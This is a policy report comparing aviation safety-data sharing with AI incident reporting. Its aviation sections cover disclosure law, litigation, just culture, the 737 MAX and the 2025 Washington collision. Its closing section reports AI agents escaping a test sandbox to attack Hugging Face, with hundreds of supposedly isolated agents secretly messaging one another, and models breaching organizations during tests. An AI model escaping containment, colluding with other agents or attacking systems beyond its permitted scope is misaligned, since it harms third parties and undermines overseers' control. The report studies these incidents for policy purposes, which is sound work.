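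Part 193 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information*, still lets the FAA release protected information in some circumstances. The FAA can publish summaries without names to explain a change in its rules. It can disclose the information to correct a continuing danger, support a criminal investigation or warn of a threat to aviation. It can also share the information with other agencies that have safety or security responsibilities. If the FAA learns the same facts from another source, Part 193 doesn't protect the information from that source.

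The other statute, 49 U.S.C. 44735 (*Limitation on Disclosure of Safety Information*), dates from 2012 and applies directly to the programs it lists, so the FAA doesn't need to issue an order. It covers material from ASAP, FOQA and audits in which observers watch crews on ordinary flights, as well as ASIAS studies based on that material. It does not cover information stripped of everything likely to identify the people or companies that submitted it, and it does not limit the NTSB's power to investigate.

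Congress strengthened both statutes in 2024. The ban in section 40123 now also binds third parties that receive information from the FAA. Section 44735 now covers information that companies submit for a safety management system, a formal process for finding hazards, judging the risk and checking that the remedies work. This extends the protection beyond voluntary programs, because it applies even where regulations require the company to have such a system.

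### The order on the national issue registry

In August 2025 the FAA proposed an order under section 40123 to protect submissions to the Aerospace National Safety Issue Registry and other work of the U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST). The National Air Transportation Association, which represents aviation businesses, stressed the importance of this protection in its comments (NATA, 2025). The FAA has since made the order final, according to AVweb's *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*.

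The order protects safety reports, risk assessments and meeting records, and the protection can last indefinitely. FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) justifies this on the grounds that a company may report a problem before anyone has confirmed it, and that releasing incomplete or unreliable information could hurt that company and discourage others from reporting. This is a good reason to protect reports of unconfirmed problems.

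But the proposal also protected information about whether a company had adopted a recommended safety measure, how it had done so and what the results were. The case for secrecy is weaker here, because the team has already confirmed the problem and agreed on the remedy. CAST's public progress figures already omitted how many airlines had adopted each measure. The FAA may publish combined figures without names, but the proposal doesn't require it to.

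The proposal also had broad exceptions, including crime, substance abuse, falsification, reckless or intentional violations, and information that would "generally demonstrate a lack of care, judgment, or responsibility". Almost any pilot's mistake could fit that last description. The FAA probably doesn't intend to read it so broadly, since that would defeat the purpose of the order, but a cautious company lawyer might.

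### The Cali and Lexington rulings

The two statutes restrict what the government can release, but crash victims can ask a court to order the airline to hand over its own copies. In discovery, the stage of a lawsuit before trial, each side must usually provide any relevant documents the other requests. A party can refuse if the documents are privileged, as letters between a client and a lawyer usually are. Two federal judges disagreed about whether ASAP reports deserve a privilege of their own.

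The first case followed the 1995 crash of American Airlines Flight 965, which hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. American refused to give the plaintiffs 23 documents from its reporting program for pilots, an early version of ASAP. The airlines' trade association supported American. In *In re Air Crash near Cali, Colombia On Dec. 20, 1995* (1997), Judge Stanley Marcus granted the documents a qualified privilege. Pilots had written the reports voluntarily and in confidence, for a program the airline ran with the union and the FAA. Marcus saw a real risk that pilots would stop reporting if plaintiffs' lawyers could read what they wrote.

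American had to show the documents to the judge in private. The privilege was qualified, so the plaintiffs could still obtain particular material by showing that they had a substantial need for it and would suffer undue hardship without it.

The second case arose from the crash of Comair Flight 5191 in Lexington, Kentucky, on August 27, 2006. The crew tried to take off from the wrong runway, which was too short, and 49 of the 50 people aboard died. Comair argued that its ASAP reports were privileged and that federal law protected them from disclosure. In 2008 the court rejected both arguments.

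According to Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008), the court reasoned that the regulations restrict disclosure by the FAA but were not meant to give airlines a privilege in lawsuits. Federal courts had reached the same conclusion in 2005 and 2007. The court also reasoned that giving the plaintiffs the reports under a confidentiality order did not amount to releasing them to the public. It declined to apply the self-critical analysis privilege, which some courts use to protect an organization's candid reviews of its own performance.

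The court thought Comair was wrong to rely on the Cali ruling, which came before the FAA wrote regulations to carry out the first of the two statutes. Marcus decided that case in early 1997, when the statute was only months old. By 2008 Congress and the FAA had decided how to protect these reports and neither had created a privilege, so a judge had less reason to create one.

Marcus better explained why pilots report, but a privilege can also hide evidence that an airline knew about a danger. Suppose several pilots had told an airline that an airport's runways were confusing, and it did nothing before another crew took off from the wrong one. The victims' families would have a strong claim to see those reports. They could question the airline's pilots instead, but they wouldn't know which ones to ask. A confidentiality order lets the lawyers read the reports without publishing them, but it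 does little to reassure a pilot who was promised that only a small committee would see hers.

Comair and its supporters had warned that disclosure would endanger the whole program. According to Kreindler's *Judge Rules in Plaintiff's Favor in Comair Lexington-Blue Grass Airport Crash*, the judge said their arguments reminded him of "cymbals banging together very loudly". So far he seems to have been right to dismiss the warning. ASAP had 73 airlines by January 2009, and the number of staff reports in the ASIAS pool grew about tenfold between 2009 and 2020. The ruling may have made some pilots less candid in their reports, which these totals don't measure. Fatal crashes are also rare, so few pilots will ever have a report end up in a lawsuit. But airlines and their employees evidently did not need a firm privilege to keep sharing.

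Neither ruling binds other federal courts. Congress could have settled the matter when it amended the statutes in 2024, but it added no privilege for an airline's own copies.

### Just culture

Most of these protections do not cover reckless or deliberate conduct. The underlying principle, which safety specialists call just culture, is that an organization punishes recklessness and willful violations but not honest mistakes. One common test is whether another competent person with the same training might have done the same in that situation. If so, punishing one pilot will do little to stop the next from making the same mistake.

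The captain of TWA Flight 514 would probably pass this test. His misjudgment was fatal, but a United crew had made the same descent about six weeks earlier.

Routine shortcuts are harder to judge. Suppose a mechanic knowingly skips an inspection step because everyone in the hangar skips it and the schedule leaves no time for it. The schedule is at least partly to blame, but he broke the rule on purpose, so an ASAP committee would normally have to exclude his report. The other mechanics would learn to keep quiet, and the airline might never find out about the schedule. But if the airline never punished such shortcuts, it would signal to its mechanics that the step was optional.

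The FAA also has a program that treats companies more leniently if they report their own violations. In 2012 Congress required FAA inspectors to verify that airlines using the program were correcting the underlying causes, according to notes in the U.S. Code. Before approving a final report, inspectors must also confirm that nobody has already found or disclosed a violation with the same root causes. An airline that could keep reporting the same problem without penalty would have little reason to fix it.

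### Europe's compulsory reports

The European Union wrote just culture into law with Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015. The regulation requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and others to report events that may pose a significant risk to safety. A European captain who entered the wrong altitude, as in the earlier example, would probably have to report it. The process works as follows:

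1. The employee reports the event within 72 hours, usually to the employer.
2. The employer has 72 hours from learning of the event to report it to the national aviation authority.
3. The employer analyzes it. If it finds an actual or potential risk, it sends the authority its preliminary results within 30 days of the employee's report, along with any action it plans to take.
4. The final results normally follow within three months of the employee's report.

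The regulation also protects people who report. Employers may not penalize employees for what they report. National authorities must keep names out of their databases and may not start proceedings over an inadvertent violation they know about only from a report. If a case begins on other evidence, nobody may use the report against its author in disciplinary or administrative proceedings.

Employees lose this protection for willful misconduct. They also lose it if they seriously disregard an obvious risk and profoundly fail in their professional responsibility, causing foreseeable damage or seriously compromising safety. An ordinary lapse of attention would not meet this standard. But the regulation leaves national criminal law in place, so European pilots still have some reason to worry about prosecution.

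European employees have firmer protection from their employers than Americans do. An American pilot's protection lasts only as long as the agreement behind ASAP, whereas a European employer can't withdraw from the regulation. The regulation also requires each country to designate a body to which employees can complain if their employer breaks the rules.

### What the public and airports do not see

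Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check the industry's and the FAA's claims about their own success. For example, the FAA says that reports of false terrain warnings fell after CAST's 2009 measures, but it has published no figure, and researchers outside the program can't get the data to test the claim.

The public also sees only a small part of what the system records. Chris Sununu, who heads the airlines' trade association, told a Senate hearing that there were thousands more near misses than the public hears about. According to AVweb's *The Close Calls We Don't Talk About*, he said there were "hundreds of them every single day". He didn't say what he counted as a near miss, and people without access to the data can't tell whether he meant serious dangers or minor deviations.

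Fear of disclosure can keep safety information from people who could fix the problem. Todd Hauptli, who heads an association of airport executives, told the same hearing that pilots and controllers sometimes withheld safety information from airports because many airports are subject to open-records laws. Yet it is usually the airport that can repaint a confusing marking or retrain ground vehicle drivers. The alert that led to the larger X at Los Angeles could reach the airport because NASA had removed the names first.

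### The 2026 audit of United's oversight

FAA inspectors can have trouble seeing an airline's records too. In February 2026, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General published an audit of how the FAA oversees maintenance at United Airlines. AirlineGeeks' *Watchdog Faults FAA’s Oversight of United’s Maintenance Practices* reports that the audit followed several incidents, including engine failures and emergency landings.

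Inspectors told the auditors that United did not give them remote access to its safety management system records. Instead, United's staff showed them "snippets" in virtual meetings. The inspectors could take notes but not photos or screenshots. They could also read the records at a United facility with a United employee present, but could not take copies away.

The auditors said airlines were reluctant to give access because FOIA did not categorically exempt these records. FOIA applies to records that an agency holds, so an airline can avoid the risk of disclosure by never giving the FAA a copy. But an inspector who sees only selected parts on a screen can't easily compare one risk assessment with another or return to one after a later failure. She also has to trust the airline to choose the relevant parts.

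This fear of FOIA seems out of date. Since 2024, section 44735 has covered information that airlines submit to the FAA for their safety management systems, and airlines can also mark it as confidential. Some inspectors didn't know they were allowed to request and review such records, according to AVweb's *Audit Finds FAA Oversight Gaps At United*. The auditors therefore recommended that the FAA teach its inspectors how the law protects these data. Some of the secrecy at United may have come from habit and confusion about the law, and training could reduce both without weakening any protection.

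Even with full access to United's records, the FAA office that oversees the airline would have struggled to use them, because a third of its positions were vacant. The office failed to complete 8 of 22 required inspections of United's essential maintenance contractors in fiscal 2023, and 13 of 22 in fiscal 2024. When the FAA lacked staff or travel money, managers told inspectors to do some inspections by video, although the agency's policy was to postpone them. The auditors warned that remote inspectors may miss or misidentify maintenance problems (Fortune, 2026).

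The auditors made six recommendations. The FAA agreed with all of them at least in part and promised to finish the work by the end of 2026. There is some reason to doubt it will, since Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources ‘Insufficient’ to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026) reports that the agency had still not acted on some of the advice it had received since 2019 about overseeing airlines' safety management systems.

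### Would there be anything to see without protection?

Defenders of secrecy usually argue that without it, pilots would stop reporting and airlines would stop sharing, so there would be no data to disclose. There is good evidence for part of this argument. Witnesses at the Flight 514 hearing said people kept quiet because they feared punishment, and airlines at first refused to let their flight data leave their own servers.

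Denmark's experience comes closer to a test of legal protection. In 2001 it made reporting compulsory for pilots and controllers and promised them confidentiality and protection from punishment. According to a 2004 guide to just culture from the Global Aviation Information Network, an international safety group, reports from Danish air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Incidents can't have become 60 times more common in that time, so controllers must have left many unreported before the change. Since Denmark introduced the duty and the protections together, the figures can't show how much each contributed.

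A legal duty to report would probably not have been enough, because an authority can punish someone for not reporting an event only if it learns about the event another way. A controller whose mistake nobody else noticed could have ignored the law with little risk. She needed some assurance that she would not lose her job for reporting it.

European law also protects the people who report, even though airlines must send the reports and their analysis of the risks to the national authority. In the United States, an FAA inspector sits on each ASAP committee and sees its reports, but when auditors checked in 2013 and again in 2021, the FAA's inspectors had no access to even the national trends in ASIAS.

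The European public learns little more than the American public. National authorities must publish a safety review at least once a year, but the individual reports remain confidential. In the United States, section 44735 doesn't protect information that no longer identifies anyone. The FAA and USAST could therefore publish how many airlines had adopted each safety measure, and how often the hazard it addresses occurred before and after, without naming any airline.

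## How much data sharing has improved airline safety

Flying on US airlines became far safer in the decade after CAST began, while the airlines were sharing more information than ever. Showing that the sharing caused the improvement is much harder. The industry's best-known figure, a fall of 83 percent, covers years in which the pooled database barely existed, and airlines in other countries became safer too. More recently, the pooled data contained warning signs before a fatal collision near Washington, but nobody was monitoring them.

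### The 83 percent figure

The FAA says the fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell 83 percent from 1998 to 2008. ASIAS gives the same percentage for the fatal accident rate and says CAST reported it in the fall of 2007. The measures differ, and the periods must too, because a 2007 report can't have included 2008. The year 1998 is also an unlikely baseline, because no passenger died on a scheduled US airline flight that year. CAST more likely compared the recent rate with the average for 1994 to 1996, the baseline for the government's original target.

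The choice of measure matters. A fatal accident rate counts every accident with at least one death equally. Deaths per 100 million passengers, which the FAA says fell by 95 percent over the 20 years to 2018, give more weight to crashes of large aircraft. By that measure TWA Flight 800 counts about twice as much as ValuJet Flight 592, although everyone aboard both aircraft died. Fatality risk can avoid both problems by adding up the share of people who died in each accident:

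**Fatality risk = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) ÷ N**

Here *N* is the number of flights, and each *x* is the share of the people aboard who died in one of the *n* fatal accidents. ValuJet 592 and TWA 800 each count as 1. The Lexington crash, which killed 49 of the 50 people aboard, counts as 0.98, and an accident that kills one person out of 150 counts as less than 0.01. The result is roughly a traveler's chance of dying on a flight chosen at random.

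Fatal accidents are so rare that a single one can change the percentage a lot. At the old rate of 0.3 per million departures, 10 million departures a year would lead to about nine fatal accidents in three years. The rate would have fallen by 78 percent if a later three-year period had two, and by 89 percent if it had one. If the risk had not changed, the chance of two or fewer would be under 1 percent, so luck is a poor explanation for the whole fall. But luck could easily account for ten percentage points of it, and including the 1996 crashes in the baseline makes the improvement look larger.

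The FAA credits CAST's work, "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities," with virtually eliminating the traditional common causes of accidents, such as flying into terrain, weather, wind shear (a sudden change in wind speed or direction) and failing to complete checklists. Regulation clearly helped reduce at least two of these. CAST's plan included terrain warning systems, but an FAA rule required airlines to install them. The FAA had also started requiring wind shear warning equipment in 1988, nine years before CAST existed.

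The pooled database, ASIAS, can't explain any of the 83 percent fall, because it began in October 2007 and didn't lead to safety measures until 2009. At best, the fall is evidence that safety was improved by the airlines' own reporting and monitoring programs and by the way CAST's members agreed on what to do.

### Safety in other countries

If sharing were the main cause, countries without such programs should have improved much less. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, has measured the risk to passengers worldwide since 1968. The figures below come from his *Aviation Safety: A Whole New World?* (2020), and the last row from *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024), which he wrote with Jan Reig Torra:

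| Period | Boardings per passenger death | Fall in risk from the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 53% |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 42% |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 52% |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 66% |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 42% |

The risk roughly halved every decade, including two decades before CAST. If the United States had just matched this trend, its risk would have fallen by about 50 percent in ten years. It fell by 83 percent instead, leaving about a third of the risk that the trend alone would have left. That difference is large enough to need explaining, particularly because the US accident rate had been flat before. Joint safety work, the bad baseline and the new equipment may each explain some of it.

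Barnett also sorted countries into three groups by risk. From 2008 to 2017, passengers in the safest group had one chance in 33.1 million of dying per boarding, compared with one in 1.2 million in the most dangerous group. The groups differ in wealth, regulation, airports and the age of their aircraft, so this gap can't measure the effect of data sharing.

The safest group is more informative because it includes the European Union, whose pooled program, Data4Safety, did not start until the late 2010s, and China, which had no voluntary pool like ASIAS. A country can evidently reach very low risk without first pooling data across airlines. But neither is a clean example of a place without sharing, because European airlines had long monitored their own flight data and China had committed to some of CAST's measures.

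### Studies of how airlines learn

*Learning from Complexity* (2002), by Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan, examined more directly whether airlines learn from mistakes, using data on accidents and incidents at US airlines from 1983 to 1997. Accident rates were lower after an airline had errors with varied causes than after it had errors with similar causes, perhaps because varied causes prompted a deeper investigation than simply blaming the pilot.

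This benefit appeared mainly at specialist airlines, which run narrower operations. Generalist airlines learned more from other airlines' experience and from improvements in technology, which supports the idea that a large carrier gains from what others find. But the study ends in 1997, when airlines probably heard about one another's accidents mostly through public investigations and informal contacts. So although it shows that outside experience helps, it doesn't show that airlines need a confidential database to learn from one another.

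*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, by Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2016), covers 1990 to 2007. They used fixed-effects Poisson regressions, which suit counts of rare events and compare each airline with its own record at other times. The result therefore isn't distorted if one airline always has more accidents than another, for example because it is larger.

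Research has found that airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious. They didn't improve after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger.

This last finding is probably the best argument for routine flight-data monitoring, which records a slightly fast approach whether or not it alarmed anyone. But the study's data end in the year ASIAS began, so they can't show whether pooling data corrected the weakness the study found.

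Russell Mills and Dorit Reiss (2014) studied the FAA's voluntary disclosure programs in *Secondary Learning and the Unintended Benefits of Collaborative Mechanisms*. They argued that a disclosure can teach airlines and the regulator about more than the violation. Their evidence is mainly qualitative, so it can show how people in the programs learn but not how many accidents the learning prevented.

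None of these studies compares airlines that joined the pool with similar airlines that had not. Such a comparison might be possible, because airlines joined at different times. Researchers could check whether each airline's rate of fast approaches fell after it joined, using its older recordings as a baseline. They would have to count precursors such as these, because there were too few accidents to compare. They would also need data that outsiders can't see, and would have to allow for the possibility that the airlines most concerned about safety joined first.

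### The goal for 2025

CAST's second goal was to cut the risk by another 50 percent. The FAA gives the period as 2010 to 2025, while ASIAS says that CAST set the goal in 2007. The ASIAS timeline runs to 2025 but doesn't include a result. Neither organization specifies the starting rate or how many years to average, and these choices can determine whether CAST appears to have met the goal.

US passenger airlines went without a major fatal crash from 2009 until January 2025, according to Daleo in *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety*. Two smaller accidents, in 2018 and 2019, killed one passenger each. The stretch ended when a regional jet collided with a helicopter near Washington, killing 64 people aboard the jet.

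A rough target follows from the old rate of 0.3 per million flights. Cutting it by 83 percent and then by half gives about 0.026. Assuming 10 million passenger flights a year, the actual risk was:

| Years averaged | Fatality risk per million flights | Compared with 0.026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2025 | 0.006 | well below |
| 2021–2025 | 0.02 | slightly below |
| 2025 only | 0.1 | about four times as high |

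Including cargo flights would push the five-year figure above the target, because a UPS freighter crashed at Louisville in November 2025, killing all three crew members. Without them, the airlines met the goal comfortably over the whole period but missed it badly in the final year. The long average is the better guide to the risk, since one collision is little evidence of a trend, but the conditions that led to that collision still need attention.

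Precursors provide more data than accidents do, but each type relates to only one kind of accident. According to Daleo, aircraft or vehicles wrongly entered runways 33 times per million takeoffs and landings in 2023, and 30 times per million in both 2024 and 2025. Nobody could have predicted a midair collision from that rate.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes revealed a different limit to sharing, because Boeing had withheld facts that airlines needed to understand their own data. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, together killing all 346 people aboard. In both crashes, a faulty sensor that measures the angle at which air meets the wing triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one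 at a time.

Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. It also discovered in 2017 that a cockpit alert for disagreement between the two sensors didn't work on most of the aircraft, but didn't tell the FAA or the airlines until after the first crash. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

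Pooled flight recordings could have shown how often the two sensors disagreed. If one gave a dangerously wrong reading once per million flights, a worldwide fleet of 400 aircraft, each making 1,800 flights a year, would have such a failure about every 17 months. But analysts who didn't know that a single bad reading could make the aircraft dive would have had no particular reason to look for these failures, and would probably have treated the disagreement as a maintenance problem.

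A pool of American data might also have contained no examples of the sensor fault, because US airlines flew less than a fifth of the MAX fleet. If the two faults had occurred on aircraft at random, the chance that neither would affect a US airline was about two in three.

The clearest warning came the day before the crash, when another crew flying the same Lion Air aircraft had the same fault. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric motor that MCAS was using and landed safely. Indonesian investigators found that the captain's entry in the maintenance log didn't mention the stall warning or the use of the cutoff switches. As with United's early descent toward Dulles in 1974, the next crew didn't know enough about a hazard that an earlier crew had survived.

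After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a change. In 2019, ASIAS studied the MAX to identify the risk of losing control of the stabilizer, the surface that MCAS moved. By then, analysts knew from the first crash what to look for.

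Boeing was a member of CAST, but membership didn't make it disclose what it knew about MCAS. It had a commercial reason to play down the system, because it had promised Southwest a $1 million discount per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. Airlines can treat a confusing approach chart as precompetitive because they all use the same one, but manufacturers compete on their designs and on how little training those designs require. A regulator probably has to demand disclosure of that kind of information and check what is disclosed.

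### The collision near Washington

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an American Airlines regional jet collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter while approaching runway 33 at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, all 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, was a member of ASIAS.

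The helicopter was following Route 4, a path along the Potomac River with a height limit of 200 feet. The collision happened at 278 feet, according to Michigan Public (2025). The route was dangerous even for crews who kept to the limit, because it passed only 75 feet below the jet's approach path, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. The Army also hadn't told its pilots how far off their altimeters could be.

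Helicopters had been coming close to airliners there for years. From October 2021 through December 2024, the airport had 944,179 commercial takeoffs and landings. The NTSB counted 15,214 close encounters between an airliner and a helicopter, or about one for every 62 takeoffs and landings. In each, the two came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, FlightGlobal reported. In 85, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

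Most of the 15,214 were probably not near misses, because a mile is often enough room when one pilot can see the other aircraft. The 85 are more worrying, and they happened about twice a month, on average, at a single airport.

The danger looked very different depending on which records someone checked. The NTSB compared several sources, which cover different years:

| Source | What it counted near the airport | Average per month |
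|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to their airlines' ASAPs | close calls between helicopters and airplanes | 1.5 |
| FAA radar data | helicopters on two routes coming within 500 feet of an arriving or departing airplane | 5.6 |
| Ground receivers | cockpit instructions to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft | 15 |
| An FAA system that flags risky encounters | airplanes and helicopters within one nautical mile and 400 feet | 390 |

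The pilots' reports also numbered 85, by coincidence, but they are a separate set of records that ASIAS found when it reviewed the ASAP reports. They cover February 2020 through October 2024. Pilots may not notice a helicopter below them at night, or may see it, keep clear and not file a report. Nationally, the FAA's database of near collisions held only about 8,700 pilot reports, according to another Michigan Public report (2025). Pilots generally judged those aircraft to be within 500 feet of each other, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, anyone relying on reports alone would have badly underestimated how often airliners and helicopters came close to each other at this airport.

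### Why nobody acted on the data

ASIAS could have detected the pattern, because it had access to data on the close encounters and to the ground receivers' records of avoidance instructions, but it wasn't actively monitoring either. This is a serious failure, because the program's second study, years earlier, had been about the same kind of cockpit instruction. Some of the operators who most needed to hear about the problem near Washington were also not ASIAS members.

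The Army did not take part in ASIAS or request data from the FAA. It had no flight-data monitoring for its helicopters, so it didn't know how often its crews flew above the route's maximum height. Its pilots hardly used its reporting system, and those in the brigade responsible filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision. Until shortly before the accident, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he could spend only half his time on flight safety.

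PSA reviewed its pilots' reports and ASIAS data on avoidance instructions, often several months after the event. But it had no access to the FAA's measurements of how close aircraft came to each other, and it didn't identify the risk either.

The FAA had the most data but still missed the risk of a midair collision near the airport. From June 2022 to May 2025, its automated system generated 874 reports of possible risks in the area. Reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls during that time. The reviewers were mostly checking whether anyone had broken a rule. Under visual separation, a controller can make a pilot responsible for seeing and avoiding another aircraft, so the two aircraft could come very close without breaking any rule.

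People at the airport had recognized the danger without any of this analysis. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a working group of controllers proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. Nothing happened, and members recalled that senior managers gave them little explanation. The group also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart. The agency refused, partly because it used the term "hotspots" only for places on the ground.

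In 2015, a report to NASA's ASRS described a near miss between a helicopter and an airplane on its way to runway 33. In 2021, GAO told the FAA to set up a way to exchange information with helicopter operators around Washington, but the airport still had no formal process when the collision happened.

The NTSB concluded in January 2026 that the FAA caused the accident by placing the route so close to the approach path and failing to review the route and the available data or act on recommendations. It also blamed too much reliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew's failure to stay clear, errors by overworked controllers, and the Army's failure to explain the altimeter errors. It listed the lack of effective data sharing and analysis among the FAA, aircraft operators and other organizations as a contributing factor.

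In *Testimony of Bryan Bedford, FAA Administrator*, given to a Senate subcommittee in May 2026, Bedford said "The issue was not a lack of data" and that the FAA had failed to turn its data into action. That is fair to say of the FAA, but the Army collected almost no data, and PSA couldn't see the most useful measurements.

More sharing might at least have helped operators learn about near misses, which, unlike most accidents, can happen without their knowledge. Many helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft were setting off avoidance instructions in airliners, because a helicopter without the same equipment receives no warning. One operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft were involved. The Army told the NTSB that it would also find such information valuable.

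The FAA also showed that it could use such data quickly once it tried. In February 2025, it began using AI tools to find other places with heavy helicopter and airplane traffic. That year, it lowered the flight pattern at Van Nuys, California, by 200 feet for a trial. It made the change permanent in January 2026, saying preliminary data showed fewer collision-avoidance alerts on aircraft landing at nearby Burbank. The FAA doesn't say how much alerts fell, but it did measure the hazard before and after the change.

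### The recommendations on data

The NTSB made 50 new recommendations after its investigation, and six of them deal directly with collecting, sharing or auditing safety data:

| Recommendation | Addressed to | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| A-26-37 | FAA | an objective definition of a close encounter, and a public database of where they happen |
| A-26-38 | FAA | prompt notice to everyone involved in events such as near midair collisions |
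| A-26-39 | FAA | cooperation with all relevant outside parties on safety management and data sharing, using the results of the audit below |
| A-26-45 | Army | flight-data monitoring for its helicopters in US airspace |
| A-26-46 | Army | a survey to find out why helicopter pilots don't file safety reports, and a plan to fix the causes |
| A-26-56 | Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General | a public audit of safety management and data sharing at all FAA air traffic facilities |

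The first, a public database, would change the American system the most. Airlines now compare themselves privately through ASIAS, whereas anyone could use a public database to see which airports had the most close encounters. The database would not need to identify pilots or airlines. A common definition of a close encounter would also let people compare airports and follow trends, as airlines can with their shared definition of a fast approach. The counts would still need careful interpretation, because a busy airport with good visual procedures could have more close encounters than a quiet airport with bad ones.

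In February 2026, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that the FAA had begun to evaluate its data but still wasn't developing a simple definition of a close call. FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame for last year’s DCA crash* also reports her complaint that the FAA had denied investigators access to some reports. She said many people had been afraid to talk to investigators.

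The FAA sent its formal replies to the NTSB's recommendations in May. The Air Current reported that the FAA said it was creating new ways to share data on near midair collisions, but that many of its other answers were vague. The FAA said it had fully addressed seven of the recommendations and planned to do the same for more than half by the end of 2027. The Inspector General's office planned to start its audit by September 2026. The Army agreed with at least the intent of every recommendation, including those for flight-data monitoring and the survey of pilots, except the one on how to organize its safety staff.

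In March the FAA also went further than the NTSB had asked by suspending visual separation between helicopters and airplanes around busy airports nationwide. Bedford told senators he thought the suspension would work better than the chart changes the NTSB wanted, but he left it to the board to decide whether it agreed (AIN, 2026).

Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'*, reports that in September the NTSB rejected the FAA's responses to 11 of its 33 new recommendations. He describes a dispute over equipment that shows pilots nearby traffic, but doesn't say whether the board also rejected any of the answers on data. The board can call a response unacceptable if the FAA disagrees with the recommendation, offers an inadequate alternative or takes too long.

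Congress may settle part of this. The Senate passed a safety bill in December 2025, and the House passed a different one in April 2026 by 396 votes to 10. The House bill's text on govinfo, the government's publishing site, has sections on close encounters, notifying people about them and analyzing the data. By late November 2026, negotiators had agreed in principle to require the traffic displays, but neither chamber had passed the compromise.

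That month the National Academies' *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed* warned that some hazards around the airport remained. According to AVweb's *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*, the researchers found that the FAA had not consistently used the information it had to spot new hazards or check whether its remedies worked.

The Army wanted to resume helicopter training near the airport. Homendy said the flights could start as early as December 1, but the FAA said it had not received a formal request and would have to approve one first (CBS News' *Army wants to resume training flights near location of deadly Washington, D.C*). If the flights resume, flight-data monitoring would let the Army check whether its crews stay below the maximum height.

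## What AI developers already share about incidents

Frontier AI developers report some of their systems' misbehavior to one another, to governments and to the public, but they have no pooled database like the airlines'. Most of their reporting channels are less than two years old, and some are still proposals. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI had worked out that its agents were responsible.

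### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when some of them got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets for other developers, between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI dates its own discovery to July 20. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, write that the agents accessed a limited amount of private data and that OpenAI called the attack the most severe event of its kind to date.

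METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also investigated the attack and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. OpenAI presumably had these messages in its records all along but, as with the data on helicopters near Washington, nobody looked at them in time.

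Like everyone else, rival developers could learn about the attack from Hugging Face's announcement and the later reports. A competitor that read METR's findings could check whether its own isolated agents were exchanging messages. But METR published them more than six weeks after the attack, and no rule had required an outside investigation. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organization GovAI, calls the investigations limited and says they left important questions unanswered.

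OpenAI might have benefited from a similar warning. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests going back to April. Anthropic may not have known about the breaches in the spring, but if it had known and told its rivals, OpenAI might have checked its test environments before July, though it might still have missed the weakness.

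CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that, that summer, AI companies often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months later, and sometimes only because independent researchers had found them.

### The voluntary channels

AI developers can share incidents voluntarily through four main channels, one of which is still a draft:

| Channel | Who reports | Who receives it | Deadline | Protection |
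|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | six large developers | the other members | none stated | limits on how members use the information |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange (proposed) | member organizations | the exchange, and anyone affected | four business days | confidential first report, no legal protection |
| OpenAI's disclosure policy | OpenAI, after an employee raises a case | the public | 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases | employees can appeal to senior leaders |
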